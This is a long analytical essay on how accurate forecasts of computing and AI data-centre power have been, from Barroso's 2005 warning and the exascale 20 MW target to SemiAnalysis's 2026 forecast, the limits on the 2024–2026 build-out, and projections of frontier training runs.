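Barroso then asked what would happen if performance per watt stayed flat. In the most extreme of his four scenarios, servers' speed and power draw would both grow 50% a year while their purchase price stayed the same. With his starting figures, four years of electricity would cost more than the server itself after a little over two years of this growth, and about three times as much after five years. He imagined power companies giving away servers to customers who signed long electricity contracts.

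Barroso's warning was conditional, and he argued for avoiding the problem by putting several simpler processor cores on each chip. AMD had just released a dual-core chip that ran about 1.8 times as fast as its single-core equivalent for less than 7% more power, a gain of nearly 70% in performance per watt. The press left out the condition, and eWeek's *Server Efficiency Is Hot Topic* reported that Barroso projected that powering and cooling a server would soon cost more than the hardware.

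Performance per watt improved about 120-fold in the leading supercomputers between 2008 and 2022, as the next case shows, and it has also improved in the GPUs that AI developers use. The table repeats Barroso's four-year calculation for a current AI data center. The cost of computing hardware, $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and the average draw, PUE and power price come from Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site.

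| | Barroso's server, 2005 | AI data center, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost per watt of average draw | $15 | $37 |
| Site power per watt of computing equipment | 2.0 | 1.14 |
| Electricity price per kWh | 9 cents | 8.34 cents |
| Four years of electricity, relative to hardware cost | 42% | 9% |

The ratio fell by a factor of about 4.6. More expensive hardware per watt accounts for a factor of 2.4, and lower cooling and power losses for 1.75. Barroso's worst case depended on hardware prices falling from $15 per watt to about $2 in five years. Instead, AI companies pay about $26,000 for an H100, almost nine times the price of his whole server, but the chip's rated power is only 3.5 times the server's average draw.

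Barroso was right that electricity's share of costs rises when price-performance improves faster than energy efficiency. If his conditional warning contained a mistake, it was using three generations of servers to predict the next five years. He also left out the cost of the building's power and cooling equipment, though he regarded it as power-related. That cost is still large. Epoch AI estimates that the building, land and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt, almost half as much as the computing hardware, though they last much longer.

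### The 20 MW supercomputer

An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 FLOP/s, by convention in 64-bit arithmetic. In 2007 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, asked a group of engineers what it would take to build one by 2015. In their September 2008 report, the engineers called then-current technology trends "insufficient" to reach exascale in the next five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*.

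The fastest machine of that year, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ran the standard 64-bit test at about 10^15 FLOP/s and drew about 2.3 MW. An exascale machine with the same efficiency would have drawn about 2.3 GW.

*Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* (2010) gives the main constraints on an exascale machine as a purchase price under $200 million, power under 20 MW and delivery in 2018, and leaves every other design choice open. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, from a December 2009 workshop, also gives 2018 as the delivery year.

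Planners set the 20 MW limit mainly to keep the electricity bill in proportion to the machine's price. Supercomputing centers commonly estimated that each megawatt cost about $1 million a year, so a 20 MW machine would cost $20 million a year to power. Over five years that is $100 million, half the planned purchase price.

An exascale machine drawing 20 MW has to deliver 5×10^10 FLOP/s per watt, about 115 times Roadrunner's efficiency. Efficiency had to grow about 1.6× a year for ten years to meet the 2018 delivery date, but it grew about 1.4×. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.1×10^18 FLOP/s on the test in 2022 while drawing about 21 MW, or 5.2×10^10 FLOP/s per watt. It arrived four years after the planned date and seven years after DARPA's.

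Frontier drew 21 MW during the test, but the site has to be able to supply more. At about $15 per watt, Frontier's cost of $600 million implies peak facility power of around 40 MW. If the $600 million figure is right, Frontier also cost three times the planned budget. Oak Ridge therefore came close to the power target as planners usually measured it, but missed the targets for date and price.

A forecast from the planned budget alone would probably have given a later date than 2022. Oak Ridge's previous machine, Summit, started up in 2018, the year planners had hoped for exascale. It cost about $200 million, drew about 10 MW during the test and reached 1.5×10^17 FLOP/s, roughly a seventh of the goal. Pilz and colleagues' growth rates for AI supercomputers give a rough idea of how long the rest would take:

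- **With $200 million to spend**, an exascale machine needed almost 7 times Summit's price-performance. At 1.36× a year, that takes about six years, until 2024.
- **With 20 MW to draw**, it needed about 3.4 times Summit's efficiency. At 1.34× a year, that takes about four years, until 2022.

Money was a tighter limit than power, and Oak Ridge got past it by paying more. Pilz and colleagues measured those rates in 16-bit arithmetic, and progress in 64-bit arithmetic may not have been exactly the same. If Frontier cost $200 million, the figure on Epoch AI's web page, the budget and the power target became achievable at about the same time.

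Nobody had these rates in 2008, when the easiest forecast was to extrapolate speed. The fastest computer had become about a thousand times faster in the previous eleven years, and the same growth would have brought exascale in 2019. But the earlier gains came partly from larger budgets and power draws, and a 20 MW cap ruled out much further growth in power. By working in watts, the planners could calculate how much chips had to improve. Their date was too early because chips improved more slowly than they had hoped.

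### SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026

By 2024, forecasters were asking how much power all AI data centers together would need. In the SemiAnalysis report *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) forecast that the IT power of the world's data centers would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW by 2026, with AI taking about 40 GW. Their US forecast, as Pandey and colleagues at the same firm later restated it, was for AI power to grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW by 2026, or about 2.1× a year.

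The firm estimated shipments of each type of AI chip and multiplied them by the power each chip needs, so its forecast in watts was really a forecast of chip production. It used 1,389 watts for an H100 and its share of the other computing equipment, which means a cluster of 20,480 H100s needs 28.4 MW of IT power. The firm then compared the forecast demand with the capacity of more than 3,500 North American data centers, including those under construction.

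Other forecasts at the time differed widely. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected AI data centers to use 90 TWh in 2026, which Patel and colleagues converted to about 10 GW of IT power. Elon Musk had said that the AI computing coming online was growing tenfold every six months. Patel and colleagues counted chips and found growth of 50–60% a quarter, or about 2.3× to 2.6× every six months.

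Pandey and colleagues wrote on December 30, 2025, that the forecast had "proved very accurate", but its target year, 2026, had not yet begun. At steady growth, the forecast implied about 13 GW in the US by the end of 2025. Epoch AI independently estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power, or about 21 GW of IT power using its multipliers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the US, which gives about 15 GW there. The forecast was therefore on course at the end of 2025.

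Three rough checks are possible for the end of 2026. None is a direct measurement.

| Basis | US AI IT power, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's forecast | Over 28 GW |
| Chips sold | About 29 GW |
| Known AI data centers | About 25 GW (14–38) |
| Growth in grid demand | About 26 GW |

The figure for chips sold starts from the 15 GW at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI computing grew 2.6× in a year. Dividing that by an efficiency gain of 1.34× suggests that its power needs grew about 1.9×.

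The figure for known sites starts from the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, mostly through satellite images and permits. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the sites have the same share of the power, the world total is about 34 GW, and 72% of that is about 25 GW. The interval in the table is wide because the coverage is uncertain.

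Quartz (2026) reports a forecast by 451 Research that US data centers of all kinds would need 75.8 GW from the grid in 2026, up from 61.8 GW in 2025. If AI accounted for all 14 GW of growth, and each watt of IT power needed 1.3 watts at the site, AI's IT power would have risen by about 11 GW. This estimate could be too high because some of the growth surely went to other uses, or too low because it leaves out onsite generation.

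The forecast was about right, perhaps slightly high. The IEA's was much too low. It expected 90 TWh for 2026, but the chips sold through 2025 would use about 150 TWh a year if they all ran at typical loads.

All three checks depend on Epoch AI's estimate of chip sales, so an error in that estimate would affect all of them. Epoch AI gets the 46% by comparing its known sites with the estimate, and the grid row adds 11 GW of growth to the 15 GW calculated from the same sales. The best-known official estimate of US demand, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is also sensitive to assumptions about chip shipments, according to Mytton in *AI data center energy in 2026*.

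A delivered chip may also sit in a warehouse for months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is meant to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are online. If a shortage of power was delaying installation, the forecast could be right about the power chips needed but too high for the power they used. Electricity records would be a better test of use. At typical loads, 28 GW of AI equipment would use about 200 TWh a year. All US data centers used 256 TWh in 2025, according to the International Data Center Authority, a think tank cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*.

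Many other forecasters have since raised their forecasts. The Electric Power Research Institute's 2026 range for data centers' share of US electricity in 2030 is 60% higher than its 2024 estimate. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) raised the company's forecast of US capacity in 2030 by 52% in about seven months, to 118 GW, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. Over two or three years, announcements are a less reliable guide than chip shipments, because a company that has paid for chips has a strong reason to plug them in.

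Working in watts also helped SemiAnalysis. A chip's rated power is on its datasheet, and buyers don't negotiate it. Making the same forecast from budgets in March 2024 would have required believing that companies would spend about $950 billion on US AI data centers in three years. That is the cost of 25 GW at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

### Targets, costs and demand

The three forecasts turned out differently partly because people could respond to them in different ways. The exascale planners would also pay for the machine, so they could keep to their power limit by waiting longer and spending more. This kind of target is a good guide to how much power a machine will use, but a poor guide to when it will be ready.

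Barroso extrapolated an electricity cost that chip makers had strong reasons to reduce. He wrote that they moved to multi-core designs more because hotter chips were hard to cool than because of the promise of higher performance. Buyers and designers have a reason to avoid ruinous electricity bills, so a trend toward such bills is a weak basis for a forecast several years ahead.

SemiAnalysis extrapolated demand less than three years ahead from production that it could largely count, and no chip buyer wanted demand to fall. Its method is less reliable for more distant dates. Epoch AI published its forecast for 2030 in the same year as SemiAnalysis, when few companies had ordered chips or power equipment for 2030.

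## What limited the build-out from 2024 to 2026

SemiAnalysis forecast AI's power needs by counting chips and assuming that buyers would plug them in. Some of those chips would have stayed in storage if buildings and grid connections had fallen behind, and companies would have ordered fewer if they had run short of money.

### The signs of each limit

A company short of one resource uses it as fully as it can and leaves the others partly idle, so each kind of shortage should leave its own signs, although most of these signs could also have another cause.

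| Limit | Sign | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Companies hold chips they can't plug in | Normal installation time |
| Power | Owners retire old chips early to free their watts | Old chips breaking down |
| Chips | Owners keep old chips, and their rents rise | A shortage of powered buildings |
| Chips | Powered halls wait for servers | Weak demand for computing |
| Capital | Companies cancel orders | Refused permits, weak demand |
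| Capital | Credit is expensive or unavailable | A general rise in interest rates |

These signs are easier to read for one company than for the whole industry. One company can have chips but no data hall to put them in while another has an empty data hall, and a world total does not show either problem.

### Microsoft's chips without a building

In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he had chips he couldn't use. Asked on an investor's podcast, BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella* (2025), whether the industry might soon have too much computing, he answered that his biggest problem was power, and getting buildings finished fast enough close to it. "It's not a supply issue of chips," he said; he had no "warm shells" to plug them into. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* explains that such a shell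 is an empty data center building that has what servers need, such as power.

Nadella's statement is first-hand support for CSIS's claim that large cloud companies own chips they can't power, but it covers only one company and includes no number. A missing shell can mean that either the building or the grid connection is late.

Nadella also blamed planning, saying that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and the other guest, had not been good at projecting demand. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests that the power shortage explains why Microsoft had slowed data center construction earlier that year. The slowdown could equally have caused the shortage, since slowing construction in spring leaves fewer finished halls in autumn.

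Microsoft rents out computing and owned about 27% of OpenAI, so Nadella had a reason to tell investors that demand exceeded supply. But he was also admitting that Microsoft had bought expensive equipment and left it idle, which makes the statement more believable.

Some idle chips are normal when sales grow quickly. The power needed by all the AI chips ever sold has been growing about 1.9× a year, so buyers acquired 27% of the total in the last six months and 10% in the last two. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang pitches Europe to adopt AI in all industries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that installing its hardware takes six months. If every buyer took that long, more than a quarter of all chips would be waiting to be installed, even with plenty of power. NVIDIA made the claim while launching a product that it says cuts the time to 14 days, so six months is probably at the slow end of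 the range.

Old chips are a weaker test than they seem. A power shortage should push owners to scrap H100s and give their watts to newer chips, but they kept the H100s and found customers for them. At $2.40 an hour, the highest rent Patel had seen, H100s bring in about $14.8 million a year per megawatt of IT power. Suppose customers pay the same per operation on any chip:

- **Blackwell** does 47% more operations per watt, so replacing the H100s would bring in another $7 million a year. The new hardware would cost $6 to $9 million a year, based on prices of $26 to $37 per watt.
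- **Rubin** does 2.7 times as many operations per watt, so replacing them would bring in another $25 million a year for hardware that costs about $9 million.

An owner with no spare power therefore had little reason to replace H100s with Blackwell chips, so the continued use of H100s through 2026 doesn't show that power was plentiful. Patel expects Rubin to reach very high volumes in 2027. If owners who can get Rubin chips still keep their H100s then, that will be much better evidence that they have power to spare.

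### Chips sold and capacity running

Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 30 GW if they all ran at full power at once, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses. Part of the last quarter's sales is an extrapolation. The estimate doesn't measure how many of the chips were plugged in.

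To find out, we need a count of running capacity that doesn't start from chip sales. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large sites built specifically for AI. According to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the sites' estimated capacity rose tenfold in 24 months to 17 GW. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* dates that figure to September 2026. The IEA's estimate is close to the 15.7 GW of IT power that Epoch AI found at its 99 sites. However, the IEA counts potential capacity, which may be more than the sites drew.

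If chip sales kept growing at the rate above, the chips sold by September 2026 needed about 48 GW. The 93 sites could hold about a third of them. The other 31 GW of chips were either in smaller sites and ordinary cloud data centers or in storage. There may have been room for them, because the IEA puts the capacity of the world's data centers at 120 GW, and 31 GW is about 30% of the capacity outside the 93 sites. Many older halls can't take the newest servers, though. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) found that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025.

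So these totals are compatible with a few idle gigawatts or with many. The IEA's estimates of electricity use don't show which, because its model starts from yearly server sales and could count electricity for chips that sat in a warehouse.

Growth rates are a little more informative. Capacity at the 93 sites grew about 3.2× a year, much faster than the power needs of chips. If a shortage of powered buildings had been getting worse, chips' power needs would tend to have grown faster than capacity. But the sites started from under 2 GW, and some of their growth probably replaced space that AI companies would otherwise have rented in older buildings.

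### Queues, permits and stalled sites

The IEA expects the 93 sites to reach about 50 GW when they are complete. It expects the world's data centers of all types to add another 120 GW by 2030, more than three quarters of it for AI. Companies have planned far more than that. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data center capacity is well above the peak load the grids can currently carry. The agency wrote that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

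Such plans have accumulated quickly in Texas. In October 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), data centers were asking to connect 143.5 GW to the state's main grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. By June 2026, requests from all large customers had reached the 474 GW that McEntush reported, and in August Texas paused approvals.

*Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the US has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting data centers to it. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time. Grid operators study requests in the order they arrive, and each study assumes that the projects ahead in the queue will go forward. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests filed since 2000, and each withdrawal may force the operator to redo the studies for projects behind it.

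When xAI's Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, and xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Plans for onsite gas have since grown much larger, and in August 2026 developers planned about 180 GW of gas plants for data centers in the US, 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW everywhere else. *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's summary of the IEA's April report, gives 70 GW of proposed onsite capacity at that time, but only 5.6 GW under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be powering data centers by 2030.

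Several large projects ran into trouble in 2026, for reasons that had more to do with consent than with generating capacity. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026) collects some of them:

- Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company financially when events beyond its control stop it from meeting a contract, for its Project Jupiter in New Mexico. State regulators had blocked a gas pipeline to the site.
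- Google halted work on two data centers in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review.
- A Microsoft project in Michigan faced delays over local permits.

The same article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data center capacity may get built in the near term. Only Oracle's case directly involved energy supply. A local refusal keeps power from a company, but a cheaper turbine or a larger budget wouldn't necessarily help.

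Workers are also scarce. Patel calls labor a very large constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again. His interviewer pointed out that about 5,000 people were working on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the country has roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel thinks companies will get around this by having factories, mostly in Asia, assemble large sections of each data center.

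### What Huang and Musk said in October 2026

Two prominent industry executives named power as a limit in the same week of October 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that Jensen Huang called power "one of the major bottlenecks" for the next couple of years. Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX is also building AI data centers, told its investors that power, cooling and infrastructure constrained AI more than chips did.

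Both statements are milder when read in full. Huang listed construction, generator deliveries and grid connections together, and said that earlier bottlenecks in wafers, packaging, memory and optical links would continue for a few more years. Musk described power and cooling as only "somewhat of a limiting factor".

Musk's plans are consistent with the view that a company can get enough power if it buys early. SpaceX wants to add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027 so that they don't hold up about 13 GW of computing. The 20 GW is roughly what it needs, since the IEA estimates that onsite gas generation has to exceed a data center's demand by 30% to 70% to be reliable, which would mean 17 to 22 GW for 13 GW of demand. Musk was also promoting SpaceX to investors, telling them that making turbine castings in-house could let it bring power online 12 to 18 months sooner than its competitors.

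Huang could both gain and lose from a power shortage. Scarce power gives customers a reason to pay more for efficient chips, and on that trip he was selling a containerized data center that companies can install quickly. But a hard limit on power would cap his sales. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia's GTC Highlights Power-Hungry Chips' Need for Energy-Efficient Solutions* reports that he expected $1 trillion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin through 2027. Shein's *Nvidia's Huang* (2025) reports that a year earlier he was already urging the industry to build its own generators off the grid. He has good reasons to want more power capacity built, whether or not power is the main limit at the moment.

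### Rents, memory and Google's empty halls

H100 rental prices are the best sign that computing of any kind was scarce. According to Patel, if new chips had been plentiful, the rent would have fallen from $2 an hour in 2024 to about $1 in 2026, when customers could get Blackwell chips in volume, and to $0.70 in 2027 with Rubin. Instead, some AI companies signed contracts for up to $2.40. He attributes this to limits on both chip production and the speed of deployment, though rents don't show how much each contributed. High rents do rule out weak demand as an explanation for the idle chips at Microsoft.

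Google had the opposite problem from Microsoft at about the same time. According to Patel, it couldn't get enough of its TPU chips made to fill its data centers, so it installed large numbers of NVIDIA GPUs. When demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, Google asked TSMC for more production and learned that it could have perhaps 5% to 10% more in 2026. NVIDIA had reserved its share earlier. Patel inferred this from data on wafer orders and data center construction, and he calls it a narrative he spun himself. If he is right, Google was short of TPUs but could still fill its data centers by paying NVIDIA's margins.

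A memory shortage affected everyone. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. The IEA wrote in April 2026 that the shortage had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027.

Memory and gas turbines were both in short supply, but memory prices rose sixfold in a year, while turbine buyers mostly had to wait. currentclimatedp lists lead times of five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. This year, a buyer can get memory by outbidding someone, which adds to the cost of every server, but can't get a large turbine by paying a modest premium. The sixfold price rise therefore doesn't mean that memory held back computing more than turbines did.

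Capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, also remained short. NVIDIA has arranged for its supplier Amkor to help quadruple the capacity available by the end of 2028. In November 2026 the IEA named packaging, memory and power equipment as the main bottlenecks and wrote that they hold down its forecast of data centers' electricity use. It still raised its 2030 projection from April's 950 TWh to 1,000 TWh.

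### Patel's case for a chip limit

Patel argued in March 2026 that the main constraint was moving from power and buildings back to chips. Companies can build a data center in under a year, and Amazon has done it in eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. Until recently, AI companies could take over production lines that had served phones and PCs, but that source is running out now that NVIDIA is the largest customer of TSMC and of SK Hynix, which Patel calls the biggest maker of AI memory.

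By 2028 or 2029, he expects the limit to be the machines that print the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these EUV tools. His estimate goes as follows:

1. A gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers of TSMC's 3-nanometer chips, 6,000 of its 5-nanometer chips and 170,000 of memory.
2. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
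3. One tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.5 tools.
4. Chip makers own 250 to 300 tools. ASML makes about 70 a year and can raise that to a little over 100 by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700.
5. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 GW of AI chips a year.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is less certain than it looks. The calculation assumes that AI gets every tool, although phones and PCs will still need some. It also leaves out improvements in the tools' speed, which Patel says he omitted for simplicity, and a planned redesign of memory chips that would need fewer EUV passes.

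Lithography limits the number of wafers, and Patel converts wafers to gigawatts using Rubin's power per wafer. If later chips drew twice as much power per wafer, the same 700 tools would support 400 GW a year. Because the limit is on wafers rather than dollars or watts, a forecaster who used it would need a figure for compute per wafer.

The cap is also weak evidence of what limited the build-out from 2024 to 2026. Patel puts current additions at 20 to 30 GW of IT power a year. Reaching 200 GW a year by 2030 would take annual growth of about 1.6× to 1.8×, which leaves a lot of room in the near term. His evidence for a chip limit in 2026 is the shortage of memory and TSMC production, while his lithography argument is a forecast.

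Patel reaches the opposite conclusion about power, which he thinks the US can scale by using many kinds of generator, at some extra cost. SemiAnalysis sells data on chip orders, data centers and power equipment, so it doesn't obviously profit more from one bottleneck than another.

### Where money ran short

The largest companies had the money. When Patel gave his interview, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft together forecast about $600 billion in capital spending for 2026. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their plans at about $725 billion. The IEA counted five companies, which spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and expected their spending to rise 75% in 2026.

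Some of that money is for later years. Patel says Google's budget covers its turbine deposits, down payments on power contracts, and data center construction for 2027. A company short of capital would be unlikely to pay that far ahead, and the deposits suggest Google expects equipment to be scarcer than capital.

OpenAI was in a different position in late 2025, having committed to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over four or five years on reported revenue of $13 billion a year. Asked about this on the podcast with Nadella, Altman said that revenue was higher and growing steeply, and that he would find a buyer for the host's shares if he wanted to sell. According to Patel, suppliers refused to sign new contracts with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, and the shares of Oracle and CoreWeave, which were building for it, fell sharply. The doubts eased once OpenAI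 raised $110 billion. During those months, capital limited how much future computing OpenAI could contract for, although machines ordered earlier kept arriving.

Patel says Anthropic deliberately signed fewer computing contracts than it could have, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't want to risk bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than he hoped. Revenue then grew much faster. Anthropic had money but had to look for capacity at short notice, from providers it wouldn't have used before or through clouds that take a share of its revenue. Patel estimated that another $60 billion of revenue would require about $40 billion of computing, or four more gigawatts at $10 billion per gigawatt per year, by the end of 2026.

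Smaller cloud companies, or "neoclouds", were still short of capital in October 2026. Huang told CNBC that demand for them was extraordinarily high and that their main problem was money, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru inteligență artificială a explodat, dar banii și energia nu ajung*, a Romanian news report. Neoclouds buy his chips, so he has an interest in investors funding them, but investors' behavior fits what he said. They were worried about CoreWeave's debts, and by November a fund that holds neocloud shares had lost more than 43% since the start of the year.

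Canceled orders, the plainest sign of a capital limit, were rare. SoftBank's $3.7 billion charge came after it revised its plans, and Oracle's notice in New Mexico followed a blocked pipeline. But investor sentiment can change quickly. In October 2026, the Philadelphia semiconductor share index had its longest losing streak since 2008. The IEA warns that data center investment has outgrown what companies can fund themselves, so the pace of building now depends partly on what lenders and shareholders believe about AI's returns.

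### Differences between years and countries

In 2023 and 2024, packaging limited the supply of AI chips. According to Patel, power and buildings became the main limits in 2025, which matches Nadella's complaint that October. In 2026, memory and TSMC's production also became limits. Patel and Musk disagreed about whether chips or power mattered more, but they spoke seven months apart, in March and October, and about different companies. Musk was describing a company planning 13 GW of computing, more than twice what Patel expected Anthropic to have at the end of 2026.

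The US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe about 5%, according to KSAT's *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026). Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose firm General Catalyst invests in AI companies, told the same outlet that Europe's big bottleneck was computing. Both power and money could explain the shortage. Electricity costs more in Europe than in the US or China, and grid connections are slow, but European cloud companies also have less money to spend than Microsoft or Google.

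China comes closer to being limited by chips alone. It generated about 10,000 TWh of electricity in 2024, and Huang has said it is building power for AI much faster than the US. But US export rules restrict the advanced chips its companies can buy, so another gigawatt there would probably add less computing than it would in Virginia.

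## Projecting frontier training runs from dollars and from watts

Power, chips and money each held some companies back between 2024 and 2026, so anyone forecasting 2030 has to assume which of them will limit the largest training runs. Most have assumed it will be power. By late 2026 companies had built enough to test the first years of these forecasts.

### Forecasts that start from power

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4× a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of several inputs would allow, and concluded that a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run and 400 times that of Grok 4's. Epoch counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would be equally fast.

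| Input | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power at several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Time lost to steps that must run in sequence | Not a matter of supply | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

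The ranges for power are the lowest, so Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chips second. The ranges overlap so much that this order is only a best guess.

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a run of 2×10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The larger run uses 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

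Epoch AI estimated the power supply by starting from about 40 GW of US data centers in 2024 and assuming 15% annual growth, in line with forecasts from utilities and banks. That gives 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW of 2023. This estimate was much too low. Rough checks on SemiAnalysis's forecast put US AI data centers at 25 to 29 GW of IT power by the end of 2026, which would almost reach Epoch AI's 2030 figure four years early. Epoch AI had called its estimate conservative, and its error shows that utilities' 2024 growth plans were a poor guide to what AI companies would build.

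Its range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus has held up better. In its latest figures, Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Hyperion would need about 4.4 GW at the whole-site efficiency of Blackwell systems, or 2.4 GW if all its chips were Rubin. Both figures are within the range, two years ahead of time.

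The run itself is harder to check because developers publish less than they used to. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, from mid-2025. If training compute grew 4× a year from Grok 4, it would reach 2×10^29 FLOP around the end of 2029, or in spring 2029 at 5× a year.

Epoch AI later worked on a second forecast with EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates the power of single runs, which it puts at 100 to 150 MW in 2025. It breaks growth in power into parts:

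Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

EPRI assumes that each year training compute grows 4.2×, run length grows 10% to 20%, and efficiency grows 33% to 52%. The higher efficiency figure includes a one-time doubling from 8-bit training, spread over five years. Power grows 4.2 / (1.10 × 1.33) = 2.9× a year if run length and efficiency both grow at their lowest rates, and 2.3× if both grow at their highest. Random draws from all three ranges gave 2.2× to 2.9×, with a central figure of 2.6×. At these rates, runs would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

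This is faster than the 2.2× a year that EPRI measured for 2018 to 2025, because EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly than it has. EPRI concedes that the parts of its forecast may not be independent. If runs stop getting longer, developers might build larger clusters to maintain the 4.2× growth in compute that EPRI assumes, or they might accept slower growth. Likewise, if efficiency jumped, they could train more instead of cutting their power use. EPRI also did not model how much power utilities could deliver, and said it was unclear whether 10 GW runs would be feasible by 2030. Its range therefore describes how much power developers would want if compute kept growing at the same pace.

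EPRI's figures for all AI data centers are already out of date. EPRI assumed 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the US, and more than 50 GW in the US by 2030. Epoch AI has since estimated that the chips sold by the end of 2025 total 30 GW. If US capacity keeps growing 1.9× a year, it will pass 50 GW around the end of 2027.

The business research company Gartner (2026) expects the power demand of all data centers to rise from 132 GW in 2026 to 290 GW in 2030 and their electricity use to pass 1,200 TWh. It warns that the grid won't be able to supply enough. Seven months earlier, Gartner (2025) expected 980 TWh. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* notes that much of the capacity in the gigawatt figure is still unbuilt, and 1,200 TWh would mean an average load of only 47% of that figure. Gartner doesn't forecast training runs, and a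 grid shortage wouldn't stop a company that generates its own power, but its revision does show how quickly forecasts of total demand are still rising.

### Forecasts that start from money, or from both

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, projected compute from OpenAI's spending. They reconstructed what the company had spent on compute for research and training since 2018, and used OpenAI's own projections, as reported in the press, for the years to 2030. They converted dollars to FLOP by assuming that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In their projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards, because OpenAI expected its spending growth to slow.

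Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower growth in computing would affect AI progress, measured by the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. If computing grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. The slowdown would delay agents that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing for experiments and not on researchers' labor, so it leaves out the possibility that AI systems could speed up research by doing it themselves.

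The slowdown starts in 2028, so it can't be checked against data yet. The spending path is the weakest input, because OpenAI's projections date from before it committed to spending $1.4 trillion and raised $110 billion, and a company's five-year plans can change in one funding round. The conversion from dollars to FLOP looks sounder over several years, but less so for any single year, because price-performance improves in jumps. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has been growing 3.5× a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49× annual growth in price-performance gives 5.2×, close to the 5× annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. If spending growth fell to 1.5× a year, the same calculation would give 2.2×.

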